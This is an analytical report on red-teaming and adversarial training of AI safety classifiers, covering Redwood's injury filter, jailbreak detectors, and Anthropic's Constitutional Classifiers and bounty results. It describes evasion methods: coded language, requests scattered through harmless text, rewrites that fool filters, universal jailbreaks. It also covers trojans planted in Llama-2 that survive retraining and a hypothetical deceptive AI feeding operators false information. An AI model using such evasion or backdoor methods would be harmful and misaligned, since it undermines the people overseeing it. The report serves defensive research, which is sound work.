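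By contrast, the detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) caught 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false positives. All four attack families try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions, so a detector that learns to recognise this aim can probably catch a new family even if the wording is unfamiliar. The result of such a test therefore depends on how similar the held-out attacks are to those used in training.

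*DARWIN*'s guard falls somewhere in between, with its final version missing 26% of attacks from families left out of its training. The figure was 38% when the attacker used in training had no feedback from the current guard, so training on attacks aimed at the guard's current weaknesses also protected better against unfamiliar attacks.

### Who gains when both sides spend more?

Howe and colleagues also measured how attack success grows with compute. If ρ is the success rate and κ the compute spent on an attack, their results roughly followed

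$$\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log\kappa + b$$

While ρ is small, it grows in proportion to κᵃ. If a were 0.5, an attacker would need four times the compute to double a low success rate. The curve was smooth for both adversarially trained and undefended classifiers, with no point at which extra compute stopped helping the attacker.

To compare the two sides, the researchers fixed the success rate at 2% and looked at how the compute needed for an attack, C_A, rose with the compute spent on adversarial training, C_D:

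$$C_A \propto C_D^{\,s}$$

The slope s was below 1 for every model size studied. If s were 0.5, the defender would have to quadruple its training to double the effort an attack requires. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness. This training took more compute in total, but attacking the models also took more. If the trend continues, attacking a large enough model may eventually take more compute than defending it, which would reverse the attacker's current advantage. But size alone did not reliably protect a model. Without adversarial training, a spam classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

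The slope also doesn't reflect that the attacker's effort covers a single text, while the defender trains once for all texts. A developer can accept a poor slope if every harmful request needs its own long search. A universal jailbreak removes this advantage because the attacker can reuse one search for many requests.

Attackers can also gain from better models without spending more on each attack. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target language models. Attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. The targets were chatbots, but if the same holds for safety classifiers, a small classifier that resists today's attacking models may not resist next year's.

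### How quickly real attacks change

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of decline using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

The researchers then retrained a detector every week on its own labels, with no new human ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the false negative rate from 4% to 0.3%, and it worked as well as retraining on fully human-labelled data. Jailbreaks shared online changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most new ones and learn from them before they changed further.

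Self-training can't handle a completely new kind of attack, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label. For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, combines the jailbreak with other harmful requests, and checks whether a language model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor still missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, but it caught some new attacks that the retrained detector had missed. All these results assume that attackers don't know about the detector. Attackers who knew about it could deliberately make changes too large for the weekly retraining to follow.

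## Has the classifier become robust, or learned to recognise the attack?

Redwood's contractors needed twice as long to beat the final classifier as to beat the baseline, and the final classifier resisted most attacks aimed at its predecessors. It would be natural to conclude that the classifier had become better at noticing injuries. But that follows only if three other things are true:

- The contractors searched for the failures that matter most.
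- The failures they still found were mild.
- The classifier caught more attacks because it understood injuries better, and not because it had learned what its attackers' writing looks like.

In September 2022, four months after Redwood announced the results, Daniel Ziegler (writing as dmz) called the tone of the first announcement "too positive" in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). He said the team regretted giving a misleading impression of how much it had accomplished. The team had hoped to build a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through, but it fell well short. The post gives reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

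### Were the remaining failures mild?

Ziegler and colleagues defined the egregiousness of a failure as a combination of how severe the injury is and how likely the completion is to describe one. One researcher rated ten attacks on each of the four classifiers, from 1 (no injury) to 10 (a specific injury of maximum severity), without knowing which classifier each attack had beaten. Attacks on the classifiers with more adversarial training received somewhat lower ratings.

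The worst of the ten attacks on the baseline shows a man insisting that he is fine while his exasperated friend points at his hand and says, "It's your only one!" The worst of the ten on the final classifier begins with a prompt in which a woman has died and woken in the afterlife. In the completion, her father is there smiling at her, which implies that he is dead too.

If the attacks really did become milder, the doubling in attack time understates the improvement, because contractors were spending twice as long to achieve less. But forty ratings by one person are weak evidence that they did. If the ratings typically varied by about two points from one attack to the next, the difference between two averages of ten would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points. A sample of ten is also too small to reveal much about the worst cases. If one successful attack in a hundred described an unmistakable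 death, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

The contractors also had little reason to write about unmistakable deaths, because a hint of an injury counted as much as a killing and was easier to get past the classifier. In one randomly chosen attack on the final classifier, a woman who has just slit somebody's throat remarks that her companion "made it look so damned easy yesterday". A careful reader will realise that there was an earlier victim. Milder attacks could mean that the classifier no longer missed blatant injuries, or only that the contractors had turned to hints because they were easier.

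Redwood's own researchers showed that blatant failures remained. One of them spent about an hour with the rewriting tool and produced a completion in which a man's heart explodes and he dies instantly. After the paper came out, Nate Thomas, a co-author, produced another in about 40 minutes. It opens with a couple enjoying a garden, and the completion then begins, "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave this a 0.10% probability of being injurious, low enough to pass the filter.

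Thomas had stated the death plainly and disguised the text around it. Before he dies, the man snaps out a list of patrol vehicles, special vessels and secret movements. Thomas produced this odd speech by going over it several times and replacing many of the words with the tool's best suggestions. The contractors had the same tool but mostly used it to make the injury itself less obvious.

The two attacks share almost the same garden scene, so they are probably variations on one discovery. The 40 minutes may therefore not include all of the original search. The attacks still refute the claim that only mild failures were left, and they show that the contractors had missed an important kind of failure.

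### Telltale signs

After publication, the team looked at how its classifier scored tool-assisted rewrites held back for validation. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier called more than 99% of them harmless, although most were injurious. The paper gives the injurious share as 67% for these rewrites and 62% for the training rewrites, while Ziegler's post gives 79% for the training rewrites. On the paper's figures, the validation set contained about 1,010 injurious snippets, and the classifier flagged at most 15 of them.

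Yet the paper reports very low false negative rates on the kinds of attack each classifier had trained on, presumably at the filter's strict threshold. Both results can be true because the filter blocks anything that scores above about 0.002. If training raised an attack's score from 0.001 to 0.01, the filter would start to block it, although the classifier would still rate it almost certainly safe.

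Such a small rise doesn't require any understanding of the injury. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning "telltale signs" of the attacks and giving similar text higher scores, without becoming more robust elsewhere. The rewriting tool probably left many such signs, because its suggestions all came from one language model and attackers picked the ones that lowered the score most, which often made the prose odd.

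Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. A model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in its training data, and fails on inputs where the feature and the right answer no longer occur together. Casper, Schulze and colleagues suggest in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) that shortcuts partly explain why Redwood's classifier remained vulnerable to the same method of attack it had trained on.

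However, the classifier hadn't learned this shortcut very well either. Suppose it could recognise every rewrite as a rewrite but could tell nothing else about it. It would have to give them all the same score s. If a share π of them are injurious, its average loss is

$$-\pi\log s-(1-\pi)\log(1-s)$$

which is lowest when s = π. With the paper's 62%, every rewrite would score 0.62 and the classifier would call them all injurious at a threshold of 0.5. (Redwood also repeated injurious examples during training, which should have pushed the score higher.) The real classifier did the opposite. Ziegler's explanation was that the models weren't smart enough to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples, and this fits the numbers better than recognition alone.

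A false negative rate can't show whether a classifier detects injuries or only the style of the attack, but a test on harmless texts in the same style could. Suppose two classifiers label 1,000 rewrites, of which 620 describe an injury.

| Hypothetical classifier | Injurious rewrites blocked | Harmless rewrites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reacts only to the style | 496 of 620 | 304 of 380 |
| Recognises most injuries | 496 of 620 | 95 of 380 |

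A classifier that recognises injuries and one that reacts to the style of the attack could both miss 20% of the injuries, but the second would also block 80% of the harmless rewrites. Redwood had enough data to measure how often its classifier blocked harmless rewrites, because labellers had found no injury in about 250 of the 1,584 rewrites from the timed comparison (16%). But the paper gives only false negative rates for the attacks.

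Results from other projects suggest the suspicion was reasonable. *DARWIN*'s guard blocked many more harmless questions when its training included no disguised harmless questions, and Vidgen and colleagues' hate speech classifiers did worse on text from unfamiliar annotators.

Recognising an attack is still useful against people who copy it, but much less so against people who can see the classifier's score and remove the signs of the attack, as Redwood's contractors could. It would also be little help with the deceptive AI that motivated the project. Ziegler expected the same problem to recur with far more powerful systems. If the attacks used in training aren't strong enough, a model may learn to handle them without learning to behave well in general.

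### Blatant failures and more frequent retraining

The classifier had seen few attacks like the exploding eyes in training. Paying contractors to find the most blatant injuries, and giving them a better tool to do it, would have addressed that gap directly. It would probably also have made labelling easier, because blatant injuries are easier to recognise.

The main drawback is that collecting blatant attacks is slow. At 40 minutes each, 1,000 of them would take almost 670 hours, and each attack would take longer as the classifier improved. That effort would be hard to justify if training on mild attacks also protected against severe ones, but Ziegler listed that as an open question. The closest later evidence comes from Howe and colleagues, who found that protection carried over from a stronger attack to a weaker one much better than the other way round. However, they varied how hard the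 attacker searched, not how much harm the text described. If severity works in a similar way, it is better to train on the worst failures available.

Ziegler had another reason for wanting to retrain after many small batches of attacks. He argued that any attack that looked like an attack would eventually fail, so contractors would have to write text that nobody could distinguish from an ordinary story. The classifier could then improve only by recognising the injuries.

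The 20 rounds of Wallace and colleagues and the fresh attacks in *DARWIN* are good evidence that frequent retraining helps. But neither project reached the point that Ziegler described, where only a real understanding of the task can help. The Go program KataGo didn't reach it in nine rounds either. Its attackers kept finding variations because their play only had to differ from what KataGo had trained on, and didn't have to look normal.

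### Larger models

Ziegler and colleagues thought that many of their classifier's failures came from its limited abilities. They expected a larger model to do substantially better but still have much the same problem, because even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people understand.

Quintin Pope tested this informally in a comment on the reappraisal. He gave Thomas's attack to GPT-3, which was far larger than Redwood's classifier. When he asked whether the text contained violence or injury, GPT-3 answered incorrectly, perhaps because of the pleasant opening. When he had it go through the text step by step, it judged each line of the garden scene harmless and then identified the death. The wording mattered a lot, since a more common phrase for eliciting reasoning often produced confused answers.

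Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because he had built the attack against one particular classifier. He thought the important question was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking the new model with the same tools. Pope answered that GPT-3 had been fooled until it wrote out its reasoning, so the reasoning had made the difference. Pope agreed that it would be interesting to see how hard such a classifier was to attack, but the tool would need changes because a written chain of reasoning doesn't provide a single score to minimise.

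Pope and Thomas both had a point. The guard that Lin and colleagues later trained to explain its verdicts supports Pope's view, but it was tested on prompts fixed in advance. Thomas's test is harder to pass. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B has about 26 times as many parameters as Redwood's classifier, yet before it was trained further, *DARWIN*'s attacker beat it on nearly every request within a few attempts.

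### Failures that take competence

Ziegler's post gives another reason for not just using a bigger model. An injury classifier can fail because it misunderstands a scene, but an AI that hacks into its own data centre and feeds the operators false information has to understand what it is doing. Improving a classifier's reading comprehension would therefore teach researchers little about preventing such behaviour.

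The post suggested two changes to the task. An injury would count only if the completion described it vividly, and the final product would be a story writer trained to avoid injuries, with no separate filter. A very weak story writer would then almost never fail, because it could describe an injury vividly only by chance. One that did fail would have to know something about how people describe injuries, so it should also be able to learn to avoid them. Ziegler saw this as a reason for optimism about alignment in general, since a capable AI only has to refrain from causing a catastrophe.

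An experiment by Casper and colleagues suggests that training a model to stop a bad behaviour may be harder than it sounds. They planted trojans in Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Each trojan was a keyword that made the model produce a particular string of nonsense, which it would otherwise be very unlikely to write. To avoid the failure, the model only had to stop producing the string. The researchers then trained it further on ordinary, desirable text without the keywords. With some settings this made the trojans stronger, even when the training included adversarial disturbances. They note that Hubinger and colleagues had seen adversarial training have the same effect in another language model. A model may well be able to stop a bad behaviour, but training that never triggers the behaviour does little to remove it.

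The change also wouldn't help anyone who needs a filter. A safety classifier that misses a disguised request for a weapon has usually failed to understand the request, which is the kind of failure Ziegler wanted to remove from the experiment.

### Attacking the model's internal states

All the remedies so far require somebody to write a text that makes the model fail, which may sometimes be impossible. In an example from Redwood's paper that Filan quotes, a model misbehaves whenever a certain calculation on its input gives a number that begins with 80 zeros in binary. A random search would need about 10²⁴ inputs on average to find one that triggers the failure, but somebody who could inspect the model might see that it checks for this pattern.

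Relaxed adversarial training makes the attacker's job easier by not requiring a complete input. Evan Hubinger set out the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). In latent adversarial training, a practical version of it, the attacker changes the model's internal activations directly.

Suppose the early layers of a model turn an input x into an internal state f(x), and the later layers g turn that state into an answer. Casper and colleagues train the model to minimise

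$$\sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is the formula of Mądry and colleagues with the disturbance δ moved from the input to the internal state. ε limits the size of the disturbance. A model may represent concepts such as injury more simply internally than they appear in text, in which case one internal disturbance could stand in for many wordings. The disturbances contain no words, so the model can't learn to recognise the words a rewriting tool uses most. However, some disturbed states may not correspond to any text.

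Casper and colleagues tested the method on Redwood's data, with the same type of classifier. They first planted eight errors by repeating each of eight mislabelled examples 250 times. Then they continued training on clean data with random disturbances, adversarial disturbances to the word embeddings, or adversarial disturbances to the third of the model's 24 layers. They tested all the classifiers on the attacks that Redwood's contractors had written, though none had trained on any written attacks.

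The researchers trained many versions with disturbances of different sizes and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy on ordinary text and accuracy on attacks. By this measure, disturbing the third layer produced a 1.1% greater improvement than disturbing the embeddings, and the advantage in removing the planted errors was 1.0%. In a similar test on image classifiers, the advantage against new kinds of attack was 68%.

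The small gain on Redwood's data is disappointing, though the test may not have suited a strict filter. The researchers measured the chance that a classifier scores a random injurious text above a random harmless one, which combines performance at every threshold, whereas Redwood cared about one threshold near 0.002. Nobody ran new attacks on the new classifiers, so the result can't be compared with the doubling in attack time. Redwood had also trained its original classifiers with small perturbations to the inputs, and this hadn't prevented the failure with the exploding eyes.

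Casper and colleagues found their method less predictable than the alternative. Its results depended heavily on which layer they perturbed, and they had no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation. In one of the two trojan experiments on Llama-2, perturbing the embeddings worked better than their method.

Since then, most of the work on this method has involved chatbots. Casper and colleagues let the attacker cause any kind of error, but in the version described in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the attacker pushes the model towards a specific harmful answer at four layers while the model learns to give a harmless one. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) applies the same idea to statements about personality and argues that changes at this level may last longer than those from training on altered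 inputs.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation the method needs. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random disturbances to the most vulnerable layers for only 20 training steps, then blends the result with the original model to limit damage to the model's other abilities. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) avoids having to retrain every parameter in the model. These projects make the technique more practical, but the test on Redwood's data is still the most direct evidence of how well it works for an injury filter, and that test showed an improvement of about 1%.

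### Was it a negative result?

Ziegler took the results as evidence that nobody should expect to achieve robustness easily in a difficult setting while making many mistakes. He did not think they showed that adversarial training fails, because the team had made too many questionable choices, from the instructions it gave contractors to the size of its models. He thought the results provided little evidence about what a better-run project could achieve on an easier task.

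When Rubi Hudson asked why the team had stopped when it had so many ideas for improvement, Ziegler replied that most of them would have meant starting from scratch. The team thought it could learn faster from simple tasks in which a program can check for failure. It worked on such tasks for several months, made less progress than it had hoped, and gave up this line of research.

Some readers thought the reappraisal was too harsh. Nathan Helm-Burger argued that an unfinished task had not necessarily failed, and suggested using the classifier to train a story-writing model that avoids violence. Others thought the outcome had been predictable, since even the much narrower problem of making classifiers robust to barely visible changes to images was still unsolved.

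Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher commenting as Dan H, thought earlier work on text was a better comparison than work on images, because other teams had already collected attacks on language models and trained on them. He also wanted experiments to show that such research improves safety specifically, rather than just making models more capable. Redwood's results couldn't establish this, because Redwood's researchers expected a larger model to reduce many of the same failures.

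Ziegler's defence is fair up to a point, but a long list of avoidable mistakes can excuse almost any disappointing result. The KataGo experiments are a useful check on it because they had no borderline cases and the team retrained KataGo against each new attacker. KataGo still lost to later attackers. Go is a very different task from reading stories, but these losses make it harder to believe that better instructions and more frequent retraining would have been enough to give Redwood the classifier it wanted.

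## Successive generations of deployed filters, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has put several generations of safety classifiers in front of its Claude models since 2025, and they are the best-documented series of deployed filters. Anthropic had much larger models than Redwood, whose classifier never guarded a product, and could pay for thousands of hours of attacks. It also chose a more modest goal. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks, because someone without expert training would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions to make a weapon. A filter that lets an occasional answer through could still prevent that person from making one.

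### Training filters from written rules

The method starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language describing what the filters should allow and what they should block. For example, recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. Anthropic then makes the training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests on every topic in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
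2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known attack methods and writes new attacks around the forbidden requests.
4. The team adds a large collection of harmless texts and fine-tunes the classifiers on everything.

Each text gets its label from its topic, so nobody has to read thousands of examples to label them, and the team can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new data. The list of permitted topics matters as much as the list of forbidden ones because it keeps the filters from blocking too much.

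The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's prompt. The other read Claude's answer as Claude wrote it and gave a new score after every token, so the software could stop an answer halfway through. Its training labels applied to whole answers, though, so it had to learn to predict from the beginning of an answer whether the whole would be harmful. If z_t is its raw score after t tokens and σ converts a raw score into a probability, training used the prediction

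$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t)+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

The weight ω rose from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. In use, the highest score so far determines the outcome, because the software cannot reverse a decision to stop. Training on that score from the start can be unstable, since only one token in each text then affects the result.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

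Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it, of whom 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of their questions. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. The team estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

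None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Many of the best reports scored well because of weaknesses in the grading. Some attackers asked a more innocent version of the question, and others got very long answers that earned points through their length. One apparent universal jailbreak was actually a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had triggered, which adversarial training could not have fixed.

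The prototype also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a chatbot. The test therefore showed that a very strict filter could withstand months of attack, but not whether a usable one could.

A second version covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic expanded the list of permitted topics, varied the training data more, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's, which was not a statistically significant difference in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The filters increased the computation required by 23.7%. Automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the filters.

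The fall from 44% to 0.38% exaggerates the improvement because the second set of rules was much narrower. With rules as broad as the prototype's, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. That is still a 25-fold reduction, but nobody had attacked this version directly.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a filtered model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close.

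The participants had two advantages over real attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left its filters unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could have retrained the filters on the first successful attacks. A real attacker, however, could continue for longer than a week.

The prototype survived more hours without a universal jailbreak, but this is only weak evidence that it was harder to break. By a rough calculation from the published hours, using the constant-rate model, attackers who find one every 3,700 hours on average have about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

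### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer harmless text, or get the model to answer in coded language. The classifier that checked the answers didn't read the prompt, so it couldn't tell what the code meant. One of Redwood's contractors had also used coded language, with the text message about snow, but Redwood's classifier could read the earlier sentences.

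These disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of questions correctly on a difficult science test, but only 32% with one disguise and 49% with another. The difference between the two disguises worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy even less.

Their solution was an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then reads the answer in the context of that prompt. It cost about 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, the team then put a smaller classifier in front of it that read all the traffic and passed on about 10%. Many false alarms were acceptable at this first stage because each led only to a second check, not a refusal.

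The final design replaced this first stage with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the internal activations Claude computes anyway while it processes a conversation. If a_t is the list of activations from all layers at token t, the probe calculates

$$p_t=\sigma(v^{\top}a_t+b)$$

where v and b are learned during training. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

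Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraphs, and then one of them turns to weapons. The label "harmful" applies to the whole of the second conversation, so ordinary training would make the probe suspicious of the opening too. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens and gave each position a weight in the loss:

$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

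Here z̄_t is the averaged score, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe isn't penalised for scoring the opening as harmless. A high score in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a large penalty.

In use, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, and the system combines their two scores. On about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work had not entered the training data, the combination worked better than either alone. The probe and the classifier also made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did. Anthropic's summary of the redesign, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports roughly 1% added computation and argues that internal activations are harder to manipulate than a model's output. The human attackers faced the probe and the classifier together,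 so their results can't confirm that claim.

### Vulnerabilities per query

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four systems in turn and counted the high-risk vulnerabilities they found. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high for detail as one from a model without safeguards. The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of these vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries, which adjusts for the different amounts of testing. The query counts in the table are rounded.

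| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 27 hours on average for the four that worked on all eight questions |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 100 hours for the one that worked on all eight |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 33 hours on average |
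| Probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 30 hours |

The rate for the last system is about a quarter of the rate for the first, but so few vulnerabilities could easily produce that difference by chance. If two systems are equally vulnerable, each vulnerability should fall on one or the other in proportion to the queries it received. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries in its comparison with the first system, so the chance that it would account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities is

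$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k}\approx 0.25$$

The same calculation gives 0.11 for the third system against the first and 0.15 for the last against the first. None of these results is significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% interval for the last comparison runs from a rate more than 100 times lower than the first system's to one 1.8 times higher. These figures were calculated for this report from the published counts and do not appear in the paper.

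The evidence is somewhat better when the last three systems are grouped, since all of them judge answers together with prompts. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If the new design made no difference, the chance of a result at least this favourable would be about 0.045. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but only with a grouping chosen after the results were known. The calculation also treats vulnerabilities as independent, although one attacker may submit several versions of the same idea.

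More testing could settle the question. If the team had attacked the last system with as many queries as the first and found vulnerabilities at the same rate, it would have found three or four. The probability would then have been between about 0.01 and 0.025.

The rules also changed during the series. For the last two systems, the team replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with their scoring guides, and raised the top bounty to $35,000. These changes probably helped the attackers, so the rates may understate the improvement. But participants also no longer had to spend credits on queries. If they sent more queries for each idea as a result, the rate would fall even if the filters had not improved. The guarded models changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, although Cunningham and colleagues expected this to have little effect.

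The discovery times are even harder to compare. The 30 hours for the last system cover only the one successful search. If failed searches are counted, as they were in Redwood's experiment, finding one high-risk vulnerability in that system took about 1,736 hours, the total time participants spent on it.

Finally, the results depend on who takes part. No bounty participant got the third system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack on the strongest filters then available.

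### Retraining or a new design?

Comparing the first system with the second gives the clearest test of architecture. Cunningham and colleagues gave the exchange classifier no special training, because their ordinary prompt classifier could already classify exchanges when given the answer as well. If the lower vulnerability rate is real, most of the reduction therefore came from giving the classifier more of the conversation. Some may have come from model size, since the old answer classifier was smaller.

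The third system combined new training, newer base models and the two-stage design. Its vulnerability rate hardly changed, but it needed less than a fifth of the second system's computation. A newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software together cut computation threefold, and screening with the smaller classifier provided the rest of the reduction. The probe cut computation by another factor of eight. Its training data was much the same as its predecessors', so this reduction came from the design.

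The best evidence that better training data can reduce refusals is the fall from 44% to 1.74% in the 2025 study. The redesign had a smaller effect than the 87% drop Anthropic reports, because that figure compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The first system in the 2026 series refused 0.073% of traffic, so the fall within the series was about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

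None of these comparisons isolates how much harder a classifier becomes to beat after training on attacks against its predecessor, which is the effect Redwood tried to measure.

### Which refusals belong to the filter?

An attack on a guarded chatbot can fail because the filter blocks it or because the model behind the filter refuses. Sharma and colleagues separated these two causes by running a sample of their attackers' prompts through different versions of the system. About 16% succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against the normal model. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The filters therefore provided nearly all the protection against these prompts. The success rate without filters was low partly because attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters.

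Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, show how to make this split without running any new queries. When a filter blocks a prompt, it returns a fixed message and the model never answers, so each refusal has only one source. If the filter blocks g prompts and the model refuses m of the rest, the filter's share of the refusals is

$$\frac{g}{g+m}$$

The researchers put the same text filter, WildGuard, in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful prompts in each setting.

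| What the filter received | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last setting can't occur in a deployed system, because an attacker who has disguised a request won't also send the plain version. But it can occur in a test. Zhang and colleagues found that several published testing programs use the same field for the original request and the text the filter receives. A team that uses one of these programs can accidentally show its filter the plain request.

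A filter can account for a large share of refusals without preventing much harm. In another test, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as plain text, but the model behind it had given harmful answers to only three of them without any filter. By contrast, a filter that could read images reduced another model's rate of harmful answers from 60% to 2%. Running the same attacks without the filter shows how much difference it made, whereas counting refusals only shows which part of the system acted.

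These were open filters, not Anthropic's, so the percentages don't apply to Claude. The distinction still applies, and it became important when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

### Claude Fable 5 before its release

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra filters for subjects such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant filters lifted and went only to trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable responded safely to 96.9% of single harmful requests across 16 policy areas, and Mythos to 97.1%. The extra filters made no measurable difference on these requests, probably because most of them fall outside the subjects the filters cover.

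The filters had a large effect on hacking tasks. On a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit flaws in web browser software, they flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that is less capable at hacking, so the user may still get an answer.

The hacking filter has a probe and a second-stage classifier, like the last system in the 2026 study. Anthropic collected examples of harmful hacking requests, varied them to resemble likely jailbreaks, and then repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers. This is adversarial training much as Redwood practised it, but with programs instead of contractors producing the attacks. Anthropic expected the filters to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but didn't expect perfect protection.

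| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete them |
| Public bounty, on Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bounty, on Fable | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
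| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks on Fable, against 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual filters |
| Trajectory Labs, on Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | Exploited a browser flaw and completed simpler tasks, but found nothing universal |

Anthropic's automated attacker could go back a step whenever the filters blocked it. The bounty hunters couldn't, and they also had no direct programming access to automate their attacks. These differences may partly explain why the automated attacker succeeded 5% of the time while the bounty hunters had almost no successes in 102,000 attempts, although the tasks also differed. The UK institute warned that its test was too short and too new to measure how robust the filters were. The comparison with Opus 4.8 doesn't isolate the effect of the filters either, because the underlying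 models differ.

### A disputed jailbreak and a government order

Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had bypassed Fable's restrictions and published screenshots of its answers. Schneier (2026) accepted this claim in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, but Anthropic disputed it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which does not bypass the separate filters. It also said that some of the answers had not come from Fable and that the rest contained only public information.

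Pliny and Anthropic may both have been right, each about a different part of the system. Persuading a model to drop its own refusals is a failure of its safety training, but it doesn't show that the filters failed. Outsiders couldn't easily check Anthropic's judgement that the answers were harmless, because doing so takes expert knowledge, and the company has an interest in the verdict.

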